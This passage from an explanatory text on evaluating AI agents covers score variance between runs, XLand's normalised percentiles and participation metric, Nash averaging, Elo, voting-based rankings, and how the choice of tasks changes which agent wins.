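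Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies between identical runs. They ran 12 combinations of model, supporting software and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for agents to repair. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. The gap persisted even when they set the model to always choose its most likely next token, because small numerical differences in the computation still changed some choices. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded.

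A standard formula gives the number of runs that each of two agents needs:

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The constant gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical σ of 1.5 points, at which detecting a 2-point improvement requires 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36.

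The number of runs needed rises sharply when each run includes new training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models by reinforcement learning, measured a σ of about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 runs and a 2-point gain 99. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) concluded that a certain kind of error could not be trained out of an agent, because the agent had succeeded in none of 14 attempts. When the researchers repeated the same training five times, the success rate ranged from 0 to 86 per cent.

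Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks in an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9 per cent and its pass^5 was 15.5 per cent. Someone who can check the results and try again may care most about pass@5, while someone who has to rely on a single attempt every time may care most about pass^5.

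## Normalised percentiles and participation in XLand

All the summaries above reduce an agent's results to one number, whereas Stooke and colleagues described each agent with 51. They designed this metric for XLand, which contains far too many games to collect human scores on all of them.

In XLand's simulated 3D worlds of ramps, platforms and movable objects, up to three players each pursue a goal. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere, being near a yellow cube or staying out of the opponent's sight, and it can include several alternative combinations, any of which earns reward. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. The agent sees the world in first person and knows its own goal, but it doesn't observe its reward or the other players' goals. An attempt lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes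 in real time, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal holds. With three alternatives of three conditions each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, not counting variations in terrain or co-players.

### Neither the mean nor the worst task

XLand has no natural task distribution, because a program generates its games. A company that wants a coding agent, by contrast, can look at which jobs come up and how often. In *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), its announcement of the work, DeepMind objects that averaging treats all the games as equally interesting, which they may not be. An agent's mean score would also hide failures and depend on the generator's settings.

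Scoring an agent by its worst task avoids having to choose weights. If an agent scores at least 0.3 on every task, its weighted average is at least 0.3 whatever the weights are. But a single impossible task makes the measure useless. This happened in XLand, where even the final agent's lowest score was 0.

Stooke and colleagues looked for a measure between these two that would favour few complete failures, competence on many tasks, and breadth over narrow skill.

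### From returns to percentiles

The calculation starts with one goal g and a set of known agents. The agent's performance on the goal is its average return over many worlds, against whichever co-players, with whichever goals of their own, hold it to the lowest return:

perf(π | g) = min over co-players and their goals of E[return of π]

An agent therefore gets no credit for a goal that it can reach only when the other players are passive.

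The normaliser is the best such worst-case performance that the known agents can achieve:

norm(g) = max over π of perf(π | g)

Both the minimum and the maximum include mixtures, in which a player chooses at random among several known policies. Stooke and colleagues call the result the Nash value of the goal, because in a two-player zero-sum game it is what a player earns in a Nash equilibrium. (Nash averaging, which uses an equilibrium to weight tasks and agents, is a different method.)

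XLand's version of rock-paper-scissors shows why the mixtures matter. Each player can hold a yellow, purple or black sphere. Purple earns reward against yellow, black against purple, and yellow against black, while every other pairing earns nothing. Suppose there are only three known agents, each always choosing a different colour, and ignore the time they need to fetch a sphere. The yellow agent earns 900 against black but 0 against purple, so its worst case is 0, and the same is true of the other two. A mixture that uses each colour a third of the time earns 300 on average against any opponent. No other mixture has a better worst case, so the normaliser is 300.

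An optimal policy's score would be a better reference, but nobody knows the optimal policy for most XLand games. The best known mixture's score is an estimate of the optimal score, and the estimate improves as better agents are trained.

Dividing the two quantities gives the agent's normalised score on the goal:

score(π | g) = perf(π | g) / norm(g)

Unlike the human-normalised score, this formula doesn't subtract the score of a random policy. An agent that earns reward by chance scores above 0, even if a random policy would have earned just as much.

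The last step is to order the agent's normalised scores from worst to best and read off the percentiles:

perc(π)[k] = the k-th percentile of the agent's scores, for k = 0, 1, 2, …, 50

The first of these 51 numbers is the agent's worst score and the last is its median.

One agent is better than another if it Pareto-dominates it on these percentiles:

perc(π)[k] ≥ perc(π′)[k] for every k from 0 to 50, and perc(π)[k] > perc(π′)[k] for at least one k

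An agent that fails completely on fewer games has fewer zeros at the start of its list, and one that is competent on more games has higher scores at the low percentiles. The list stops at the 50th percentile to favour breadth. If an agent excels at 40 per cent of games and earns nothing on the rest, all 51 of its numbers are 0.

Pareto dominance over normalised percentiles is a looser test than Pareto dominance task by task, because the list of percentiles doesn't record which game produced which score. A new agent can lose several of its predecessor's skills, gain a few others and still dominate it on percentiles. Anyone who depends on a particular skill has to check it separately.

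### Participation

Stooke and colleagues define participation as the percentage of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. It is closely related to the percentiles. For example, if the 6th percentile is the first one above 0, the agent earned reward on at least 94 per cent of the games.

Participation is the share of tasks in which an agent earns any reward, so one rewarded step out of 900 is enough for a task to count. An agent that satisfied the goal of every task for only one step, about an eighth of a second, would have 100 per cent participation.

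Participation can require very little of an agent, as in the task Stop Rolling. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom nor in the agent's grasp. The agent from the fourth of five generations of training repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward during each brief fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked the sphere's path with its body. It often trapped the sphere against a wall and then earned reward for the rest of the attempt without moving. Both agents participate in the task, so they score the same on participation, although only the fifth-generation agent had found a way to stop the sphere.

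Under the rules of Stop Rolling, even an agent that does nothing should earn some reward while the sphere rolls down. Other XLand tasks also reward inaction. In Stay Where You Spawn, the player earns reward for remaining where it started. In hide and seek, the hider earns reward on every step when the seeker can't see it, so a hider that never moves still participates as long as the seeker doesn't see it right away.

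### The test tasks

The test set has 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. Stooke and colleagues combined each pair with seven kinds of co-player to make 11,746 tasks. They didn't draw the pairs purely at random, because a random sample of a few thousand tasks could miss whole regions of XLand.

To make the worlds, they trained a separate agent to find an object while an evolutionary program made the terrain harder as the agent improved. They saved worlds from every stage and sampled evenly across the stages, so the test set ranges from open rooms to complicated terrain. They also added worlds with features that the process rarely produced, such as a single central island or a narrow, door-like gap between two areas.

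The XLand team sorted the games by competitiveness and balance. Competitiveness is the share of rewarding situations in which some players earn reward and others don't, and balance is meant to measure whether one side has a built-in advantage. They chose an equal number of games for each combination of competitiveness and balance, spread evenly over goals with different numbers of alternatives and conditions. They left out games in which the agent's goal is always met or can never be met.

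This stratification greatly changed the mix of games. Games assembled at random are almost never fully competitive, so Stooke and colleagues needed a search program to create enough of them. Their final agent's normalised scores were higher on more competitive games, so it probably scored better on the stratified set than it would have on a random sample.

Of the seven co-players, one never moves and one acts at random. The other five are agents from earlier phases of the project, trained on simpler versions of the test games or on only part of their range. The performance formula uses the hardest co-player, but each co-player counts as a separate task in the test set. In 3,356 of the 11,746 tasks, the agent faces a co-player that stands still or acts at random, and those tasks count towards participation as much as the others.

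Training excluded all test games and worlds, as well as games that differed from a test game only in object colours. The test is zero-shot, whereas AdA, a later XLand agent, gets several trials.

### Results over five generations

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. At the start of each generation after the first, the new agents learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. The table compares the agent after two generations with the final agent.

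| Agent | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two generations | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After five generations | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The early agent's uneven results reflect how it learned. The first two generations trained with self reward-play, which rewards an agent for satisfying its goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again. This encourages the agent to explore and to change things in the world, but it doesn't teach the agent to keep the goal satisfied, which is how a player collects a high return. From the third generation, the agents trained on the ordinary reward, and their percentiles quickly passed the early agent's.

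Participation rose by only 4 points between the two agents, while the 10th percentile rose by 59. One reason is that participation had little room to rise. If the remaining 5 per cent of tasks are impossible, the early agent was already earning reward on about 96 per cent of the possible ones.

In a chart, DeepMind gives slightly lower figures for the final generation, with 94 per cent participation and a median of 110 per cent. The results come from one sequence of five generations, with no estimate of how much they would vary between runs of the whole process. They also don't show how much training the agents needed to reach this level of skill. Each final-generation agent had trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

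### Scores above 100 per cent

An agent in the set of known agents can't have a normalised score above 1, because the normaliser is the best score in that set. On the test tasks, Stooke and colleagues kept the normaliser fixed and based it on the same pretrained policies that served as co-players. The final agent was not in this reference set, so its median could reach 112 per cent, which means that on its median task it scored 12 per cent more than the best mixture of older agents.

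The score of 112 per cent is relative to two trivial policies and a few agents that had trained on simpler or narrower tasks, not to perfect or human play. Weak references like these produce high scores, as the beginner did in the 2012 Atari results.

The choice of reference also makes one finding harder to interpret. The final agent had its highest normalised scores on games that were competitive, involved many conditions or required it to change several things before it could earn reward. Stooke and colleagues conclude that their agents improved most in the hardest parts of XLand. That improvement is relative to the older agents, and agents trained on simple games are likely to be weakest on complicated ones. A high normalised score on those games may therefore reflect the older agents' low scores as much as excellent play by the final agent.

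The researchers also report a score that doesn't depend on other agents, for a set of 42 hand-designed tasks. The final agent's average return was 585. The maximum is 900, so the agent achieved at least 65 per cent of the best possible return. This lower bound is loose because even a perfect player usually loses reward while travelling to the objects.

### The tasks nobody could solve

Stooke and colleagues say that their agent earns reward on every test task that a human could solve. Its participation is 95 per cent, so this claim depends on their excluding the other 5 per cent of tasks as impossible.

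The XLand researchers inspected the tasks on which none of their agents ever scored and found four causes. Some tasks required the agent to put its opponent on a particular floor. Others required it to make a co-player hold an object. In one task, a rare fault in the physics simulation placed an important object out of reach. The last task combined two conditions that together required the agent to put the co-player on a particular floor. Without these tasks, participation is 100 per cent.

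The explanations are plausible, since a player can't force another to pick something up. But the researchers don't report having people try the tasks, and they looked for impossible tasks among the agents' failures. The claim of full coverage therefore depends on their judgement of the tasks that could disprove it. DeepMind calls the exceptions "a handful", but 5 per cent of 11,746 is nearly 600 tasks. Each pair of game and world appears with seven co-players, so this is equivalent to about 84 of the 1,678 pairs.

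Whether an agent can move a co-player to a certain floor also depends on the co-player. In Make Follow Easy, a hand-designed task with the same kind of goal, the co-player's policy is to follow the agent. The final agent never earned reward on this task. After about 30 minutes of extra training on it alone, the agent consistently led the co-player to the right floor, so it had originally failed because it lacked the skill.

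The claim doesn't extend to the hand-designed set, where the final agent earned no reward on six of 42 tasks, so its participation was 86 per cent. Three of the six required it to steer another player to a place, and two required it to use objects as tools. In the other, it could see a cube but had no direct route to it. In tasks where a chasm separated the agent from its target, it often needed to build a ramp, but it fell into the chasm and couldn't get out. Its training worlds had no such traps.

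### Ranking the four agents

The percentiles rank the four invented agents in a different order from any earlier summary. The table still uses human-normalised scores for now, with a score of 0 taken to mean no reward.

| Agent | Worst | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | Median | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 5 of 8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 of 8 |
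| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8 of 8 |

C beats D because it is higher at every percentile. Both beat A, whose percentiles from 0 to 50 are all 0. B also beats A, because it equals A at the lowest percentiles and is higher at the median. B can't be ranked against C or D, because it is worse than both at the lowest percentiles and better at the median. Pareto dominance ranks four of the six pairs when applied to percentiles, but only one when applied to individual tasks.

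Ranking D above A is hard to defend if the purpose is to find a capable agent, because D is barely better than chance at anything, while A matches or beats the human on three tasks. The metric puts A last because it leaves out roughly the better half of each agent's results, which contains all of A's successes. A's 51 numbers are therefore the same as those of an agent that never moves.

Because the percentiles stop at the median, agents also get no credit for improving on what they already do best. C could raise its scores on any three of its tasks to 50 without changing any percentile up to the median. This is useful to someone who wants to eliminate failures, because an agent can't make up for them with a few very high scores. But the metric may leave out the difference that matters when choosing between two reliable agents.

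### When the normaliser moves

The four agents can also be scored with a normaliser like XLand's. These tasks have no co-players, so the normaliser on each task is the best score any of the four agents achieves. It is 13 on the first task, 2 on the second, 1 on the third and 1.2 on each of the rest.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
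| C | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

C's median falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and its worst score falls from 0.6 to 0.05, although C behaves as before. Its scores are now uneven because each one also depends on how well the best of the other agents did. The ranking of the four agents happens to stay the same.

A new normaliser can also undo a ranking. Suppose agent X scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two tasks and agent Y scores 0.5 and 0.9. Y has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0.4, and the higher median, 0.7 to 0.65, so Y dominates X. If a third agent then doubles the best known result on the first task, X's scores become 0.45 and 0.4, and Y's become 0.25 and 0.9. Y still has the higher median, but X now has the higher minimum, so neither dominates.

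Stooke and colleagues let the normaliser change in this way during training. They tracked progress on a validation set, a second collection of held-out tasks with 2,900 pairs of worlds and games. Its only reference policies at first were one that never moves and one that acts at random. After each generation, the best new agent joined the reference set and became a co-player. A validation score of 80 per cent was therefore harder to achieve in the fifth generation than in the third.

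The researchers argue that a moving normaliser is unavoidable when nobody knows the best possible score, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that in multiplayer games, finding better agents and finding better ways to evaluate them are the same problem. But a moving normaliser can't show how much the agents have improved, so the researchers froze the one for the test set. A frozen normaliser makes the generations comparable, but it becomes outdated as agents surpass it, and the median of 112 per cent suggests that this had begun to happen.

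### Training on the metric

Stooke and colleagues also used the metric in population-based training, in which several agents learn at once and weaker ones are periodically replaced. From the third generation, the system checked every 100 million steps whether one agent dominated another on the validation tasks. If so, it replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, with small random changes to the training settings.

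For these checks, the researchers used only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and required their sum to be more than 1 per cent higher. To estimate how much the whole procedure contributed, they replaced population-based training with a simple trial of eight fixed settings in an experiment similar to the third generation. This lowered the best agent's 10th percentile by about 20 per cent. Losing selection by the metric explains only part of that drop, because population-based training also tunes the training settings.

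The agents could not have memorised the test tasks, since the validation set used different games, worlds and, apart from the two trivial policies, co-players. But the same generator produced the validation and test sets, and the same metric scored both. High test percentiles therefore show that the training achieved its aim, and the hand-designed tasks are a more independent check on whether the agents are broadly capable.

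Pareto dominance can leave several candidates unranked, so the researchers needed another way to choose one agent to teach the next generation. In the first two generations they chose the agent with the highest participation, and after that the one with the highest 10th percentile. Among the four invented agents, C and D would tie for first on participation. On the 10th percentile, C would rank first and D second, ahead of B, which beats the human on five of the eight tasks.

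## Rankings from populations and game equilibria

XLand's normaliser uses game theory to set the scale of each goal, while Balduzzi and colleagues use it in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to decide how much each task should count. Their method, Nash averaging, treats a table of scores as a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a task. The first player receives the agent's score on that task and the second loses the same amount, so the first looks for strong agents and the second looks for tasks on which those agents do badly.

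Both players may randomise. If p(i) is the probability of picking agent i, q(j) the probability of picking task j, and S(i, j) the agent's score on the task, the players are solving

max over p, min over q of Σ p(i) · S(i, j) · q(j)

The task player's probabilities in a Nash equilibrium of this game, q*, become the task weights:

rating of agent i = Σ q*(j) · S(i, j)

An ordinary mean gives every task equal weight. In Nash averaging, one player chooses agents, and an opponent sets the task weights to keep the best agents' scores low. A task that every agent finds easy usually gets no weight. All agents that the first player chooses with positive probability have the same rating, because the player would otherwise drop the weaker ones. No other agent can have a higher rating.

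A game can have many equilibria, and they can give the same agent different ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, −Σ q · log q, which is the one whose probabilities q are as even as the equilibrium conditions allow. A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one such equilibrium, because if two different equilibria tied for the highest entropy, a blend of them would also be an equilibrium and would have higher entropy than either.

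### Solving the game for the four agents

The agent player can guarantee 0.6 by always picking C. The best mixture of A and B guarantees only 0.545, and adding C to that mixture raises the guarantee toward 0.6 but never above it. The agent player therefore picks C every time.

The task player has to keep every agent at or below 0.6. B scores 1.2 on tasks 4 to 8, so those five tasks can have at most half of the weight. The other half must go to tasks 1 to 3, where A scores 13, 2 and 1. Nearly all of that half has to go to task 3 to keep A's rating down. The most even weights that satisfy both limits are almost 0 on task 1 (about two parts in 100 million), 0.1 on task 2, 0.4 on task 3 and 0.1 on each of tasks 4 to 8. The ratings are:

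- A: 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6
- B: 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6
- C: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- D: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The three-way tie comes from the choice of equilibrium. A, B and C aren't equally general, since A fails five tasks, B fails three and C fails none. Weights of 0.55 on task 3 and 0.09 on each of tasks 4 to 8 are also an equilibrium, and they give A a rating of 0.55, B 0.54 and C 0.6. The agent player only ever picks C, so its probabilities of picking each agent are more informative here than the ratings.

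Nash averaging gives A almost no credit for its score of 13, and it puts D far behind the rest. But A still ties for first, mostly because it matches the human on task 3. Like scoring by the worst task, Nash averaging can't rank agents if the suite contains an impossible task, because the task player would put all the weight on that task and every agent would tie at 0.

### Why copies make little difference

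Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a rating that, unlike a mean, stays the same when someone adds copies of a task or an agent, a property called clone invariance.

Suppose a suite lists the same task twice. The duplicate gives the task player no new way to lower any agent's score, so the agent player can still guarantee the same score. If the task player divides the task's old weight between the two copies, every agent's rating stays the same, and neither player has a reason to change strategy. Any such split is therefore still an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy rule selects the even one. The same argument applies to copies of agents.

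In the running example, tasks 4 to 8 might be five versions of one game. Replacing them with a single task lowers B's mean from 0.75 to 0.3. Under Nash averaging, the single task gets the total weight of 0.5 that the five shared, and B's rating stays at 0.6.

The argument is complete only if the game has one equilibrium. Copying preserves the set of equilibria, but it can change which of them has the highest entropy. For example, in the version with tasks 4 to 8 merged into one, if task 3 is listed twice, the highest-entropy equilibrium puts 0.21 on each copy of task 3, 0.09 on task 2 and 0.49 on the merged task. A and C stay at 0.6, but B falls to 0.588 and no longer ties with them for first place.

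*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem with entropy. If a player has two distinct strategies and the second is listed nine times, the most even distribution gives those nine copies 90 per cent of the probability instead of half.

### Atari with equilibrium weights

Balduzzi and colleagues applied their method to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. They used a standard solver, which finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy.

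Only five games received any weight: Double Dunk (0.32), Centipede (0.29), Private Eye (0.22), Asterix (0.13) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.05). Five of the 20 agents, including the human player, tied for first with a rating of 0.354. When all games were weighted equally, the human averaged 0.470 and the best agent averaged 0.755. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that agents had seemed better than people because the suite contained many games that suit current agents and few that test particularly human skills.

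The tie is weak evidence that people and agents were equally good, since agents with positive probability in the equilibrium always tie. But it shows that some weighting of the games put no agent ahead of the human. That stopped being true two years later, when Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games and so came out ahead under any weighting.

### Elo ratings and cycles

In games such as chess and Go, agents play each other, so the evaluation data are wins and losses. The usual summary is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players. The predicted probability that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

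P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent is a ten-to-one favorite. After each game, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points, where P is the predicted probability of that win and K is usually 16 or 32. The loser drops by the same amount. An upset therefore moves the ratings much more than an expected result does.

Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for every match. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by the same amount, because A usually loses to C and B usually beats C.

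Cycles also occur among real programs. In a set of Go results, one version of AlphaGo beat another in 70 per cent of games. The second version beat the program Zen every time, but Zen beat the first in 60 per cent of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, which adds a few numbers per player to describe these cycles, predicted the right winner in all three.

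Elo can also rank agents on a suite of tasks if the tester treats each task as a match that the higher scorer wins. Among the four invented agents, C wins 16 of its 24 comparisons, B wins 15, A wins 9 and D wins 8. Every pair meets equally often, so Elo ranks the agents in that order. B outscores C on five of the eight tasks, but C ranks higher because it beats D on all eight, while B beats D on only five. Adding more agents like D would increase C's lead.

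Another method, α-Rank, allows for cycles. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deviation Ratings* that it imagines a process that moves between strategies, and rates each strategy by the share of time the process spends on it in the long run. Roughly, the process moves from a strategy to others that do better against it. In rock-paper-scissors it keeps circling, and rock, paper and scissors each get a rating of one third.

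### Ratings that depend on a handful of tasks

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object that Nash averaging may ignore most of the available evidence. When they applied it to eight learning agents on 54 Atari games, four games received all the weight and four agents tied for first. When they added a human and a random player, all the weight again went to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. The weight on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 0 to 0.40.

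They found the same problem in AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. GPT-4 ranked first on seven of the eight. Nash averaging put 0.865 of the weight on web shopping, the one task where GPT-4 was not first, and the rest on household tasks. With these weights, GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The results also depend on how the tester scales the scores. With raw Atari scores, the task player would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent's score is a large negative number. Because copies of a task don't count, a tester can't give an important task more influence by listing it twice.

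Balduzzi and colleagues had acknowledged some of these limits, writing that the method takes an adversarial view, takes control away from the user, and is only as good as the set of agents and tasks. The adversarial view suits someone who wants to know how agents compare on the tasks that are hardest for the best of them. It is less useful to someone choosing a model for a known mix of work, who has little reason to let web shopping determine almost the whole ranking.

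### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose a different approach, Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. A voting rule then combines the rankings, so scores on different tasks don't need to be normalised to a common scale.

The eight tasks of the running example cast only two kinds of vote:

| Tasks | Votes | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
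|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 | A | C | D | B |
| 4 to 8 | 5 | B | C | D | A |

Plurality counts how many times each agent ranks first. The version of approval voting used here gives one point to each of the top two agents in each vote. The Borda rule gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for fourth. Copeland's rule counts how many other agents each agent beats head to head. One agent beats another if it ranks higher on more tasks.

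| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Borda | 9 | 15 | 16 | 8 |
| Copeland | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

B beats every other agent head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It wins under plurality and Copeland. C always ranks second and wins under approval and Borda.

Copeland's rule puts D above A, as XLand's percentiles do. D's lead of 0.05 over A on task 4 counts for as much as A's lead of almost 13 over D on task 1. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that rankings discard information about the size of a difference.

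Adding a copy of an agent can change the winner under some rules. Suppose a second version of B is added and always ranks just below the original. With five agents, first place is worth 4 Borda points. B's total rises to 23 and C's to 19, so B overtakes C. Lanctot and colleagues therefore consider clone consistency, which means that adding near-duplicates of an agent doesn't change the outcome for the others. Some rules have this property, but the Borda rule doesn't.

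Copies of tasks change the result, and Lanctot and colleagues allow this on purpose so that testers can decide how much each task matters. If tasks 4 to 8 are really one game and share one vote, A wins three of the four votes and becomes the Condorcet winner. The tester has to judge whether the five similar tasks were included by accident or reflect how often that kind of work comes up.

A tester may also want population consistency, which means that if two separate groups of tasks produce the same winner, combining the groups should not change it. No deterministic rule can guarantee this and also choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which avoid the conflict by returning probabilities over the agents. The method solves a game in which each of two players picks an agent, and the payoff is the number of votes by which one agent beats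 the other. It uses a Nash equilibrium, as Nash averaging does, but every task contributes to the payoffs.

In the running example, B gets a probability of 1. Removing the winner and solving the game again gives the full order B, C, D, A. On AgentBench, GPT-4 won the first round alone, instead of tying with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across the Atari games, all nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tested ranked the learning agent Rainbow first. Adding the human and random players left the order of the original eight almost unchanged.

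They also tested whether voting could predict results in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using 31,049 games between people. Copeland's rule and two versions of approval voting predicted the order of finish in unseen games better than Elo, while Borda did worse.

### Equilibrium ratings for language models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers. The site turns those choices into Elo-style ratings, which depend on the prompts that users happen to send.

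Liu and colleagues simulated what could happen if developers built models to maximise such a rating. Each simulated model had a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of them. Under Elo, successive models specialised in the skill most common among the initial prompts. They specialised more when the simulation also added the prompts that best separated the existing models. With equilibrium ratings, successive models improved at different skills. The experiment shows what each rating rewards, but not how much real developers have followed those incentives.

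Nash averaging doesn't fit this setting directly, because each comparison involves two models and a prompt. Liu and colleagues set up a game with three players. One picks a prompt and gets a higher payoff when the two answers differ more in quality. The other two each pick a model and try to have the better answer. Games with three players can have many unrelated equilibria, so the ratings depend on which one the method selects. Liu and colleagues select one with a new measure of entropy that counts copies of a strategy as a single strategy. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the models' answers and warn that it may prefer its own, so the ratings are not an objective ranking.

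Marris and colleagues avoid selecting an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players may coordinate their choices and none would gain on average by switching to one fixed strategy. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it, which is zero or negative in equilibrium. To calculate the ratings, the method makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies that can go no lower, and repeats this for the rest. Several equilibria may fit the result, but they all give the same ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies of a strategy leaves the ratings unchanged, however many players the game has.

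### Ranking agents with fewer tests

All these methods can start from a finished table of scores, but filling in the table for language models can cost thousands of dollars. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 methods that build a ranking as results come in. In each round, a method chooses one task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking.

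In the first test, Lanctot and colleagues fixed a true ranking of eight simulated agents and gave each of 50 tasks a random variation of it. The second test used the published means and standard deviations of eight Atari players, including a human and a random player, on 57 games. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds. The error combines the share of the true top three that a method missed with the share of pairs it put in the wrong order. An error of 0 is perfect.

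| Method | Simulated, similar tasks | Simulated, varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts agents' ratings to reduce disagreement with the individual comparisons. Proportional representation, which chooses a small set of tasks whose rankings represent the whole suite, did best when the simulated tasks varied widely. Elo was never the best method in the table, but it was dependable in all three tests even though it handles cycles poorly.

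Plain averaging did very well on the simulated tasks but worst on Atari, even after the researchers rescaled each game's scores to a 0–100 scale. They take this as a warning about combining scores from different tasks. Nash averaging did badly in every test, though the tests used different versions of it. The Atari version updates continuously, and the version used on the simulated tasks recomputes the equilibrium as data accumulate.

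These errors depend on what counts as the true ranking. Nobody knows it for the Atari players, so Lanctot and colleagues used the order that disagrees least with the rankings from the 57 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization has an advantage here because it minimises a similar kind of disagreement. The simulated tasks also vary around a consensus ranking. Nash averaging instead measures how well agents do against an opponent who picks the tasks, so its large errors show only that it is a poor way to find a consensus.

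## How the choice and weighting of tasks changes the result

Nash averaging lets an imagined opponent set the weight of each task. In most test suites the designer sets the weights, often without intending to, by deciding which tasks to include. On the eight tasks of the running example, agent B leads C on the capped mean by 0.625 to 0.6. If the designer leaves out tasks 7 and 8, C leads B by 0.6 to 0.5.

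Each agent has the same capped score on all of tasks 1 to 3 and the same capped score on all of tasks 4 to 8, so the reversal depends only on how the weight is split between the two groups. If w is the share of the total weight on tasks 4 to 8, the capped means are 1 − w for A, w for B, 0.6 for C and 0.05 for D. A wins when w is below 0.4, C when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and B when it is above 0.6, so D can't win under any weights.

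| What the tester does | w | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all eight tasks equally | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6 | B |
| Drops tasks 7 and 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |
| Splits task 3 into two similar tasks | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.6 | C |
| Merges tasks 4 to 8 into one | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.6 | A |

An ordinary mean weights every task equally, so, unlike Nash averaging, it gives a domain more influence when the designer divides it into more tasks. One remedy is macro-averaging, which averages the scores within each domain and then averages the results. The tester still has to decide how to divide the tasks into domains, much as XLand's designers had to decide which properties to spread their test games over, and this decision can change the winner. If tasks 1 to 3 are one domain and tasks 4 to 8 another, each domain gets half the weight and C wins. If tasks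 1 to 3 are three separate domains, tasks 4 to 8 get only a quarter of the weight and A wins.

### How often rankings change

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of tasks changes model rankings in four published suites. For SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, they used the scores of more than 55 models to re-rank them on every combination of tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings differed in the order of the top three models.

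Many of these models were variants of the transformer, so their scores may have been close enough for a small change to reorder them. The ranking of agents that differ more from one another can also change easily. In the running example, B has the highest capped mean in 35 of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, C in 30 and A in 5.

For the other suites, Dehghani and colleagues mostly used Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they agree on none.

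- **VTAB** has 19 image tasks, on which they compared 32 models. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, so the two agreed on roughly four pairs in five. Some tasks had a negative correlation. The suite's three groups of tasks each favoured a different model.
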